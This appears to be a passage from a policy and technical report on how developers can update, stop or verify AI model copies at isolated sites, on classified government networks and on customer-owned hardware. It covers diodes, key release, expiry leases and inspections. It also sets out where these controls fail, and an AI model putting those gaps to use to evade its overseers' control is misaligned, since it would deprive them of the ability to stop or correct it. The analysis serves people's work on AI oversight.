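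A site that answers questions would need at least two diodes, one for incoming prompts and one for outgoing answers. The incoming path could be fast without giving a thief a fast way to take data out. A sender gets no acknowledgement through a diode, so it can't tell which pieces were lost, but it can send everything several times. If a terabyte is sent in 1,000 pieces and each has a 1% chance of getting lost each time, three rounds leave only a 0.1% chance that any piece is missing. Over a 10-gigabit link, the three rounds take 40 minutes.

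The missing return path matters more for control. A site that can't reply can't vote in a two-phase commit or request a lease, but it can still receive a lease by broadcast, as Gray and Cheriton proposed for system files. To confirm that it has switched versions, the site has to include a version number and hash with the answers it sends out, or someone has to check in person. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) describe a more isolated terminal that runs the model locally, receives data by broadcast, gets its session keys over a separate optical channel and has no route back to any outside network. They support the design with a formal argument and have applied for a patent on parts of it.

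RAND lists fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access as constraints on where its centre is useful. Fixed software probably affects updates most. New weights with the same structure could run on the programs already installed, so a safety fine-tune of the same model should be among the easier changes. A new kind of model might need different programs, and engineers would have to repeat any proofs the change affected. A developer could therefore keep such a centre on one model design for years and change only the weights.

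RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and thinks they can be built now with proven technology. That is a big change from its 2024 study, which judged SL5 out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues are less optimistic about hardware, noting that current commercial accelerators still have gaps and that chip makers take years to develop new security features. Their design also has to support training and research, which may explain part of the difference. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its claim has not yet been tested by building a centre.

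### Copies on classified government networks

A developer may lack the authority to install an update at a site run by someone else, even when the technology allows it. The clearest public evidence comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

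The dispute was partly over control of copies already in use. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in April that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic has no visibility into the model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". It added that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. In an earlier filing, summarised by LLMBase, Anthropic's head of public sector said that the company's staff can't log in to the Pentagon's systems and that both the government and the cloud provider must approve an update.

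The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats it as undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor into a model deployed in a national security system, though Anthropic had an interest in saying so. On that evidence, Anthropic can offer version 8 but can't install it or stop version 7 from running.

A customer can stop using a model on a closed network. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's order of 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and no later than 180 days. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but that retraining the users would take far longer. Anthropic offered to keep supplying models and engineering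 support during the transition for as long as it was permitted. None of this establishes that anyone erased the weights, since the files can stay on disk after a customer stops using the model.

A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work. A developer could do this through an update, without remote access, because it decides how the next version behaves before delivering it.

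Such a customer therefore has more reason to distrust a safety fine-tune that adds refusals than any other kind of update. It may test the fine-tune for weeks, or keep version 7. The cases concerned the designation, so they don't settle whether a government has to install a safety fix that a developer considers urgent.

### Copies on a customer's own hardware

When a company runs a closed model in its own building, the developer may keep the key. In NVIDIA's design, the customer controls which prompts go in, where the answers go and what the system logs. Fortanix, which supplies the key service in one implementation, says no operator can override a failed check.

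The customer can then decline to install version 8, and the developer can block the use of version 7 by refusing its key the next time the machine requests it.

| | Classified network, according to Anthropic | Customer's hardware, developer controls the key |
|---|---|---|
| Install a new version | Government and cloud provider must approve | Customer must install it, and developer must release the key |
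| Refuse a new version | Government or cloud provider | Customer |
| Stop an old version | Government | Customer at any time, developer at the next key request |

Strict checks can also stop a customer who has done nothing wrong from running the model. Fortanix says that even a slight deviation from the approved software is enough for the key to be withheld. If the customer installs an urgent security patch for the operating system before the developer has approved it, the model may not start again. Unless the developer approves such patches quickly, the customer has to choose between leaving the machine unpatched and going without the model.

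If the building has no outside connection, the key service has to be inside it, so the developer can no longer refuse a key remotely. Unless the developer has arranged something in advance, it is then in much the same position as with a classified network.

### What the developer can arrange in advance

The simplest arrangement is a fixed delivery schedule. Suppose a closed site handles 200 requests a second and gets a drive every 30 days. A safety fix that is ready at a random time waits 15 days on average, and in that time version 7 answers 259 million requests. If one answer per million is harmful, that makes about 259 harmful answers. An emergency courier who takes a day would reduce the number to about 17. The real figures may be lower, because a closed site usually has fewer users and its operator knows who they are. The contract should provide for both scheduled and emergency deliveries.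 Each scheduled delivery should also include a newly signed statement of the current version, to guard against freeze attacks.

An expiry date limits how long a site can keep using old weights if no delivery arrives. The developer can attach a 45-day lease to each monthly delivery, which leaves about 15 days for delays. The site then needs a clock that its operator can't turn back. Extending the lease takes only a few hundred bytes, which someone could carry into the building as a printed code.

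A military customer, though, has reason to object to an expiry date, because it could stop the model in the middle of an operation and the developer could use renewal as leverage in a dispute. A government might accept an expiry date if it can issue an emergency extension itself, but then the date no longer guarantees that version 7 will stop. Commercial customers have less reason to object, since many already pay for software that stops when a licence runs out.

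Without an enforced expiry date, the developer depends on the contract. It can require the customer to install a safety fix within a set number of days, report which version each machine runs, and erase old copies along with their backups. It should also name the person who can approve an update at a weekend. A contract can't stop a running model, and a court may take months to enforce it, but it settles in advance who decides on updates. The developer can also promise to deliver safety fixes separately from other changes, so that a customer who distrusts the developer has less to test.

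Someone still has to check that the customer did what it promised. The site can send a hash despite the outgoing cap, since sending one takes a fraction of a millisecond at 1 megabit a second. If the operator allows no reports at all, an inspector can bring the random number to the site, run the hash check there, and compare the result with one the developer computed beforehand. The inspector can work for the customer, so the developer's staff don't need clearance to enter.
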